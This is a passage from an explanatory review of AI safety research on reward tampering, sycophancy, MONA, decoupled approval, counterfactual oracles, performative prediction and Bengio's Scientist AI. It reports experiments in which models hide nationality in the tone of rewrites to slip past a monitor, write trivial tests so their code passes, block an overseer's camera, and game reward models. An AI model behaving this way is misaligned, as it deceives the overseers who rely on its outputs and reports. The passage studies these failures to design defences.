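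Krueger and colleagues proposed moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner could benefit from its own investments. This reduced the failures to near the baseline in most versions of the two tests but did not work well in the recommender.

Chatbot developers also compare whole models. Suppose a company gives two chatbots to different users for a month and keeps the one with better ratings in the last week. If one chatbot has made its users more trusting, it benefits from that trust, even though training scored each answer alone. OpenAI's A/B tests of the GPT-4o update could have rewarded effects of this kind if they ran long enough for earlier answers to influence later ratings. The Q-learner's mistake could also occur with chatbots. If a chatbot consistently flatters its users, they rate each new answer after earlier flattery has won them over, and the latest answer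 may get credit for the combined effect of all the flattery.

### Influence incentives and the length of the horizon

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives a formal definition of an incentive to influence someone. Let $\theta_t$ be the person's cognitive state at step $t$, meaning any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how they evaluate things. Let $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ be a policy that always does nothing. Over $H$ steps, an objective creates an incentive for influence if

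$$P(\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi^*)\neq P(\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

for every policy $\pi^*$ that is optimal under it. In words, the system cannot do its best without changing how the person would otherwise have developed. For a question-answering system, doing nothing means staying silent. The definition is deliberately neutral, and a correct answer that removes someone's doubt counts as influence just as a lie does.

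Lengthening the horizon can create such an incentive. In one of the paper's examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He hates the first one, so the system loses 100 points, but it turns him into a believer, and the system gains 100 points for each later one. Influencing Bob increases the total reward only if the horizon is at least three steps, so a system with a shorter horizon leaves him alone. The paper proves a general version for people who have two possible cognitive states and cannot return from the second to the first. If influence raises the average long-run reward above the best that is possible without it, then every optimal policy uses influence when the horizon is long enough. For example, if persuasion loses 20 points at first and then gains half a point per answer, the system recovers the loss after 40 answers.

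Shortening the horizon can also create an incentive. The paper's example is clickbait, which gets a click now but makes users distrust later recommendations. According to the paper, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a chatbot's honest answers always earn a rating of 7, while a flattering answer earns 9 but leaves the user wary enough to give the next answer only 3. Training on single answers would favor flattery, but training on pairs would favor honesty, because two honest answers total 14 while the flattering answer and the one after it total 12.

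The paper concludes that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive for influence. A short horizon can both protect against harm and cause it, because one-step training neither rewards nor penalizes an answer for its later effects. *Long-term Measurements* proposes adding the missing penalty by using measures such as users' loss of skills as training feedback. That could discourage slow harm, but it would also reward a system for changing those measures in unintended ways.

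Influencing the evaluator can be optimal even at a horizon of one if the rating comes afterwards. If the converted Bob does the rating, converting him is worthwhile even over a single step. The paper compares standard RLHF to this arrangement because people rate answers in retrospect. It also lists RLHF as an example of a myopic objective, which uses the person's state at the moment of the action. For a single answer, the two objectives differ only in whether the rating reflects the evaluator's state before or after reading, and a real evaluator can rate only after reading.

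One experiment suggests that some exploits depend little on whether the reward covers a single reply or a whole conversation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compares training on single replies with training on simulated conversations, where the reward is the average score of all the replies. The policy learned to game the reward model in both cases, partly with the same tricks, such as asking several questions at once and framing questions as a choice between options.

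### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method that keeps the short horizon but still lets a system learn to do things that pay off later. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step $i$, the policy maximises

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. Rewards from later steps do not count. The foresight comes from the overseer, so the system should learn only those long-term strategies whose value the overseer can see in advance.

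Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment is the closest to a question-answering system. A language model first rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalises any mention of it. The model then reads only the rewrite and accepts or rejects the application. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

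Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrites without the monitor detecting it. The rewrite described a Welsh teacher's finances reassuringly when her income barely exceeded her expenses, but for an otherwise identical English teacher it called the margin extremely low and in need of careful consideration. The model's decisions depended on nationality, yet the monitor almost never applied a penalty. MONA used the same rewards, but the reward for the decision no longer reinforced the earlier rewrite. The model then scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its performance.

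In a second experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it wrote correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the task. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones. In the third experiment, an agent on a simple grid was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Using the original experiment's released data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that an ordinarily trained agent blocked the camera to score twice in 91.5% of cases, while an agent trained with MONA never did.

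The protection depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues tried replacing the overseer's prediction with a test run, in which a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision from the rewrite. The model learned to signal nationality through a tone that the frozen copy responded to, and the cheating returned. In the extreme case, an overseer who waited to see all the consequences of each act and then rated it by the total reward would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning one step at a time. Training that rates single acts can therefore still select them for their outcomes if the ratings measure those outcomes.

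Liang and others propose reducing sycophancy by showing evaluators a simulation of what happens after someone follows an answer. This hindsight might expose flattery that sounded good at first, but it also makes approval depend on outcomes, and multi-step cheating returned in the loan experiment under that condition. Farquhar and colleagues, who discuss the proposal, prefer to use foresight and address sycophancy by other means.

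Heath tested approval from a model trained on data, which is closer to what developers could use in practice. The best version never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for MONA with exact approval. Heath attributes the poor result to training it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Because the agent learned so little, the result provides little evidence about whether it would learn to cheat.

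Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot prevent cheating within a single step, such as sycophancy. They prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards but does have one to control the current approval, for instance by making a human rater expect good results. If each episode consists of one question and one answer, there are no later rewards to remove, so MONA is the same as ordinary training on that rating. Developers could divide an answer into shorter steps and rate each paragraph as it appears. Later ratings would then not reinforce an early paragraph that prepares the reader for a false conclusion, but each paragraph could still mislead whoever rated it.

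MONA may also make systems less capable, because it can't easily teach a strategy whose value no overseer could foresee. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for the systems of 2025. They also say that it removes the reward for multi-step cheating but does not guarantee that a model won't cheat, since the model may pursue aims acquired in some other way.

### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates the action a system takes from the action a person rates. In each situation, the system draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, a person rates the other, and training uses only that rating.

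To see why this helps, suppose an agent can work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating the system records next. It does each half the time. In ordinary training, working receives 1 and tampering receives 10, so training reinforces tampering. With decoupling, the agent tampers half the time whichever action it asks about, which adds 5 to both average ratings. Working then averages 6 and tampering 5, so training favours working by the correct margin of 1.

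In the general proof, the recorded rating of the queried action $k$ is $\delta(s,k)+c$, where $\delta(s,k)$ is the honest rating and $c$ is the distortion caused by the action taken. The average update to the policy's parameters includes the term

$$\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=0.$$

The two expectations separate because the system draws the two actions independently. The second is always zero because raising the probability of some actions lowers the probability of others by the same total. The distortion therefore drops out if it is the same for every action the system might ask about.

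Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks represented the feedback, so the agent could change its feedback by moving the blocks. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, not from people.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
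| One-step approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| One-step approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

One-step approval accounted for most of the improvement. Agents trained with it tampered if they came across the blocks while collecting apples but didn't go looking for them. Decoupling reduced the remaining tampering and, with the policy-gradient method, brought it down to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. Uesato and colleagues caution that the results depend on the task, because the short horizon helps less when opportunities to tamper lie along the agent's normal path. A system that sends every answer to an evaluator has such an opportunity each time it answers.

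For a chatbot, decoupling would mean showing the user one answer and asking them to rate another. This would help when the influence of the first answer carries over to later ratings. If a compliment puts the user in a generous mood, it raises the ratings of all the answers that follow equally, so training doesn't reinforce the compliment. Paid evaluators who rate answers to other people's questions already provide some of this separation, but users who rate the answers they have just received don't.

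Decoupling does not help when the rated text itself influences the evaluator. Uesato and colleagues note that their assumption fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise their own ratings in particular. They suggest that decoupling may still work if the system rarely takes such actions. Suppose a true answer deserves a rating of 1 and a false one deserves 0, but the false one gains 2 points if the user has also just seen it as the system's reply. If the system gives the false answer 10% of the time, that answer's rating rises by only 0.2 on average, so the true answer still scores higher and training makes the false one rarer. But a persuasive false answer gains its 2 points whenever an evaluator reads it to rate it, whatever answer the system showed the user, so it scores 2 against the true answer's 1 however rarely the system gives it.

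### Effects that remain

One-step rating removes an important incentive. Training no longer rewards an answer for making someone who uses the chatbot every week more dependent, more trusting or easier to please next month, unless comparisons between whole models or ratings based on outcomes bring that reward back. An answer can still have those effects because, as Krueger and colleagues point out, removing an incentive for a behaviour is different from forbidding it. If flattery earns a high rating now and also creates dependence, one-step training will reinforce the flattery and so increase dependence.

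Rating each answer on its own does not reduce the answer's effect on the evaluator before they rate it. That effect is an outcome, though only a few minutes away, and the selection claim requires no other. The objection is therefore a good reply to anyone who thinks RLHF on single answers rewards long campaigns of manipulation, but it does not refute the claim that such training favours answers that make a good impression whether or not they are true. Decoupling fails here because the evaluator still reads the answer they rate. The counterfactual oracle separates reading from rating completely by learning only from answers that nobody reads.

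## Scoring answers against events instead of readers

A weather service can score its forecasts with a rain gauge, which gives the same reading however convincing the forecast was. If developers trained a question-answering system only on such scores, no reader's judgement would enter the training. However, people may still act on a forecast before the event. That makes no difference to rain, but a forecast that a share price will rise may lead people to buy the share and push the price up.

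In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a way to block this second route too. They assume that the oracle is superintelligent, that it seeks as much reward as possible, and that at least one of its possible answers would get its readers to release it from confinement. Their main design, the counterfactual oracle, earns reward only for answers that nobody reads.

### The counterfactual oracle

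Someone asks the oracle to forecast a number $F$, such as a company's profit next year. The oracle gives an answer $o$, and a random device decides what happens next. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally the device hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic system then waits for the company's results and scores the answer. The reward is

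$$R=I_E\cdot S(F,o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and $S$ compares the forecast with the outcome. $S$ has to be a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who cannot influence the outcome gets the best expected score by reporting what they really expect. One such rule is $S=-(F-o)^2$, which makes the expected reward

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid o]=-P(E)\Big(\mathrm{Var}(F\mid E)+\big(\mathbb{E}[F\mid E]-o\big)^2\Big).$$

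The answer $o$ affects only the last term. It can't change the chance of an erasure, which is random, or the company's profit after an erasure, because nobody has read it. The oracle therefore does best by setting $o=\mathbb{E}[F\mid E]$, the profit it expects if nobody reads the forecast. An answer meant to trick readers into releasing the oracle gets no reward if they read it, and scores worse than this forecast if it is erased.

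This removes the second step of the approval argument. Published answers still change what readers believe, but, unlike in decoupled approval, readers' reactions don't influence the reward. However, the oracle learns slowly. If answers are erased 1% of the time, it would have to answer about 100,000 questions to learn from 1,000 of them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, company $i$ made a profit of $26-i$. If people read it, the profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural network, trained only on the erased cases, learned to forecast the profits.

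For company 20, the profit without a published forecast is 6, so the trained network forecasts 6. If people read this forecast, the profit becomes $0.7\times6+0.6\times6=7.8$, and the forecast is 1.8 too low. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since $0.7\times6+0.6\times10.5=10.5$, but the network never learns from published forecasts. In the simulation, its error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for published ones. Based on the figures, even a perfectly trained network would have an average squared error of about 19 on published forecasts.

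Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that an answer about what happens if nobody reads it describes the wrong world, because anyone reading it knows it has been read. An investor who wants to know company 20's profit gets the wrong number. For warnings, however, the world in which nobody reads the answer may be the right one to ask about. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people want a forecast of a risk to help prevent it. If an oracle forecasts that a bridge will collapse and engineers then repair it, the forecast was useful even though it turned out wrong.

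### Which questions qualify

The automatic system must be able to settle the question after an erasure. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the oracle learns to answer whether a medical treatment will work only if someone tests the treatment even when the answer is hidden. For many questions that people ask chatbots, such as whether an essay is good, no instrument can settle the answer. Developers could ask the oracle to predict how a panel will rate the essay, provided that the panel never sees the prediction. The oracle could not persuade the panel, but it would learn the panel's opinions, including its mistakes.

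People must also do without the answer after an erasure, which is hard if they needed it. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (Rubi and Johannes) warns that they would probably ask again in other words, or ask another oracle. Suppose that whenever one oracle's forecast for company 20 is erased, investors read a rival oracle's forecast of 6. The profit is then 7.8, so the first oracle learns to forecast 7.8. If the rival learns from cases in which investors read 7.8, it moves to 8.88. The forecasts keep rising towards 10.5, the forecast that makes itself true. Erasure then no longer prevents self-fulfilling forecasts, even though each oracle learns only from its own unread answers.

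### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but limits the oracle to a short list of answers they consider safe. At the extreme, it can only answer yes or no. If the list names companies and the question is which share will perform best next week, the reward could be 1 for naming the best performer, 0 for naming the worst, and evenly spaced values in between for the others.

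An answer that consists only of a company's name can't include an invented study or a flattering remark. The oracle can still influence events, since naming a company may lead people to buy its shares. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it. They also require each reward to depend on only one answer, because a series of harmless answers might add up to a dangerous message. Two oracles create the same risk, because even if every five-bit message is safe, two of them combine into one of 1,024 ten-bit messages, some of which may be unsafe.

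Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this design can handle questions without an objective test. To choose a research project, people could fund the oracle's suggestion along with a random project, then reward the oracle by how much better its suggestion turned out. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow that comparison to be entirely subjective. Human approval then decides the reward again, though the judges can look at two finished projects instead of an argument for one. They may still favour the oracle's project unless someone hides which one it chose.

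### Forecasts that make themselves true

Publishing every forecast and scoring it for accuracy would be simpler, but announcing a forecast can change the outcome. Researchers call such forecasts performative. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the usual scoring rules then no longer guarantee honesty.

In their example, a newspaper's AI announces the probability $p$ of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability becomes

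$$f(p)=p-1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

Announcements of 10%, 60% and 90% come true exactly. The table adds a fourth announcement and gives the expected score of each under the quadratic rule. That score is twice the probability given to the outcome that occurs, minus the sum of the squared probabilities of all outcomes.

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance afterwards | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
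| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

A forecaster that maximises its expected score announces that a bank run is certain. This slightly overstates the probability, and it nearly guarantees a disaster that announcing 10% would probably have avoided. The forecaster scores well because its announcement makes the outcome easy to predict, which requires neither a preference for bank runs nor a reader's approval.

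Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate. With two possible outcomes, a designer can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like. But the stakes become extremely uneven, as if a human expert earned millions for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small in every case.

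These results assume a forecaster that accounts for its influence on outcomes and uses it to raise its score. Rubi and Johannes ask whether training would produce one. They consider an oracle trained on historical data, where the outcomes were settled before the oracle existed. On that data, reporting honest probabilities and maximising the score give identical answers, so the training data cannot favour either policy.

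The policies could differ after release. Suppose announcing an 80% chance of A would make A 80% likely, and announcing 30% would make it 30% likely. The score-maximiser picks 80%, because the outcome is then more predictable. The honest reporter has no preference between the two. Rubi and Johannes think training may favour honest reporting because it is simpler, since the score-maximiser has to estimate the same probabilities and then do further calculations. This is a reasonable guess about training on historical data, but it would not hold if developers kept training the oracle on the scores of its published forecasts.

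*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests a test. Researchers tell a model they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask it which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They then tell the model they will ignore its answer and ask again. If it predicts simpler experiments only in the first case, it may be choosing futures that are easy to forecast.

Developers can also remove the incentive by changing how they update forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues describe methods that hold the last outcome fixed, move the forecast towards it, announce the new forecast, and repeat. In the bank example, a first forecast of 50% falls to 10%, and one of 70% rises to 90%. The process no longer favours predictable outcomes, but what happens to the bank now depends on the first forecast.

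### The Scientist AI design

Bengio and colleagues propose a different way to keep readers from influencing training. Their Scientist AI has a Predictor, which estimates the probability of statements, and a Scaffold, ordinary program code that decides which estimates to release. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and nothing that happens after the Scaffold releases an answer may affect that round of training.

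The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. When asked how likely a bank run would be if it announced a 90% chance of one, it should answer 90%. Bengio and colleagues distinguish knowing these effects from being selected for them. The Predictor would have a reason to cause bank runs only if training had selected some versions of it because of what their announcements caused. They call training consequence-invariant if it does not select versions this way. This rule applies to choosing among saved versions of the Predictor as well as to updating its weights.

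Their formal definition compares futures that were equally likely before training. If two such futures were swapped, a consequence-invariant training process would treat the correspondingly swapped Predictors in the same way. One of their examples shows why symmetry is needed as well as accuracy. A marker on a number line moves one step left or right each turn. If a predictor announces a probability between 25% and 75% that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the actual probability. The predictor could announce 75% when the marker is left of +5 and 25% when it is to the right. This would steer the marker to +5, and all the forecasts would be perfectly calibrated.

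A predictor with the required symmetry must give mirror-image answers at mirror-image positions, so if it gives 75% at +3, it must give 25% at −3. The steering predictor gives 75% at both, so it fails. But a predictor that steered towards zero would pass, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and also say that it is hard to certify from a system's behaviour that its training was consequence-invariant.

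When several forecasts would each come true if announced, something still has to choose among them. Bengio and colleagues leave this to the Scaffold, which must follow written criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. Heitzig, an outside researcher who regards his work as complementary to theirs, would remove the choice by reporting a range. He imagines a start-up that succeeds with probability 10%, 80% or 90% if the oracle announces that figure, and 40% if it announces nothing. His rule gives a range from 10%, the forecast that repeated questioning would reach, to 40%, provided that readers react to a range no more extremely than to the figures within it. A variant gives a wider range that includes all three self-fulfilling figures, so people still have to decide which rule to use.

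### Separating a claim from its truth

Even without feedback from readers, training can reward a system for repeating what people say. If a thousand web pages state that humans use only 10% of their brains, a model trained to imitate text learns to say so too. Bengio and colleagues would instead record each statement as an event, in the form "this page claimed that humans use only 10% of their brains". They would record only direct measurements, computed results and proofs as plain facts.

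The Predictor then has to explain why the claim appears on the pages. A second component, the Explainer, proposes possible causes, which must always include that the claim is true. Another possible cause is that the writers copied a popular myth. Brain scans that show activity throughout the brain fit this second explanation better, so the Predictor can give the claim a low probability while correctly predicting that many people will repeat it. Users can ask either whether the claim is true or what people say about it.

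This works only if the Predictor's "true" does not come to mean "widely believed", a version of Demski's worry about learning the label instead of the concept. Bengio and colleagues argue that a real fact explains reports, measurements and translations in many settings, so it gives a shorter description of the data than explaining each speaker's statements separately would. They treat this as an assumption for researchers to test. It is most plausible where measurements are common. Where nearly all the evidence is testimony, "true" and "widely believed" may predict almost the same data.

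They describe what converting text into such records must achieve but give no finished algorithm. They also say the Predictor should not start from an existing language model, so developers would have to build its abilities from scratch. They argue that the Predictor could in principle match a language model's predictive power but have not trained one to test this.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

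Even when the training target is honest, training produces many imperfect predictors along the way, and one of them might be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. Before the Scaffold releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor's own estimates to check whether releasing it would raise the probability of that event too much. They call a predictor dangerous if, even with this check, its answers raise the log-odds of the event by more than a chosen limit compared with releasing nothing.

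They sort predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far each is from the honest target. Let $R_{\text{shell}}$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. Let $C_{\text{bad}}$ limit the factor by which training can raise that share within a band. At every training step,

$$P(\text{dangerous})\leq C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

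The bound holds because the dangerous share in each band is at most $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average over the bands is too. If the initial share were one in a billion and training raised it at most a thousandfold, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If training could raise it a billionfold, the bound would be 1, which is true of any probability.

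The argument therefore depends on whether both numbers are small. For $R_{\text{shell}}$, Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users before serious harm followed. If each mistake occurs in 1% of predictors and the mistakes are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 mistakes is $10^{-20000}$. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

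The mistakes are probably not independent, because one underlying error could cause all of them. A predictor that wrongly rated emotional dependence as harmless might approve all 10,000 messages, and if 1% of predictors had that error, about 1% would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues concede that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors barely affect the training loss.

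For $C_{\text{bad}}$, they argue that nothing steers training toward dangerous predictors when it gets no feedback from consequences, so it could concentrate on them only by accident. Consequence-invariance supports this estimate, but the proof of the bound does not use it. Nobody can calculate either number in practice. Researchers could look for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, though finding none would not prove it.

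The guardrail depends on a separate assumption that approved answers, even from a perfectly honest Predictor, don't add up to too much risk. If the effects accumulate, 100 answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05 multiply the odds by about 150. Bengio and colleagues say developers would have to check this assumption for each use.

### Objections to Scientist AI

One objection is that any capable system trained to reduce its prediction error might learn to make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues answer that this would not lower its error in training, because the data are fixed. This shows that the training signal does not reward such behavior, but it does not rule out a network that develops aims of its own for some other reason. They address that possibility by arguing that dangerous predictors are rare.

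Another objection is that the Predictor might internally represent something its answers do not reveal. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer must state its reasoning in sentences, and that the Predictor checks each one. They accept that this only partly solves the problem, since some internal representations may have no equivalent in words. Their argument also does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data, deliberate misuse, or groups of interacting Predictors.

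*Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, an independent forum critique, is more pessimistic, arguing that the design would have the same alignment failures as AI agents and that the method would fall short in both theory and practice. It also questions the idea of an AI that can predict the world but cannot model itself. That objection applies less to the 2026 design, in which the Predictor explicitly models the effects of its released answers.

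People could also restore the feedback without changing the training code. Suppose a company trains a new Predictor every year and keeps whichever design had the most forecasts come true. Some forecasts would come true because people acted on them, so the company would favour self-fulfilling forecasts even if every training run used fixed data. Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect when they repeatedly copied the best of several one-step learners. Bengio and colleagues forbid such selection, but the managers who decide which product to keep are not bound by their paper.

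Customers could do the same by choosing between companies. Suppose one design in ten sounds more certain than its evidence justifies, and customers always prefer such a design. In a market of five independent designs, they would find at least one to choose 41% of the time. This selection is far weaker than millions of training updates. It could easily favour a simple trait such as overconfidence, but it is much less likely to produce an elaborate plan.

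In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Yoshua Bengio acknowledged that people want and are building agents with goals, and suggested that in the near term a Predictor could improve the guardrails around them. The Predictor would then judge proposals from an agent trained by other people. If those people rewarded the agent for getting proposals approved, training would favour proposals whose danger the Predictor underestimated, even though the Predictor had never learned from anyone's reaction.
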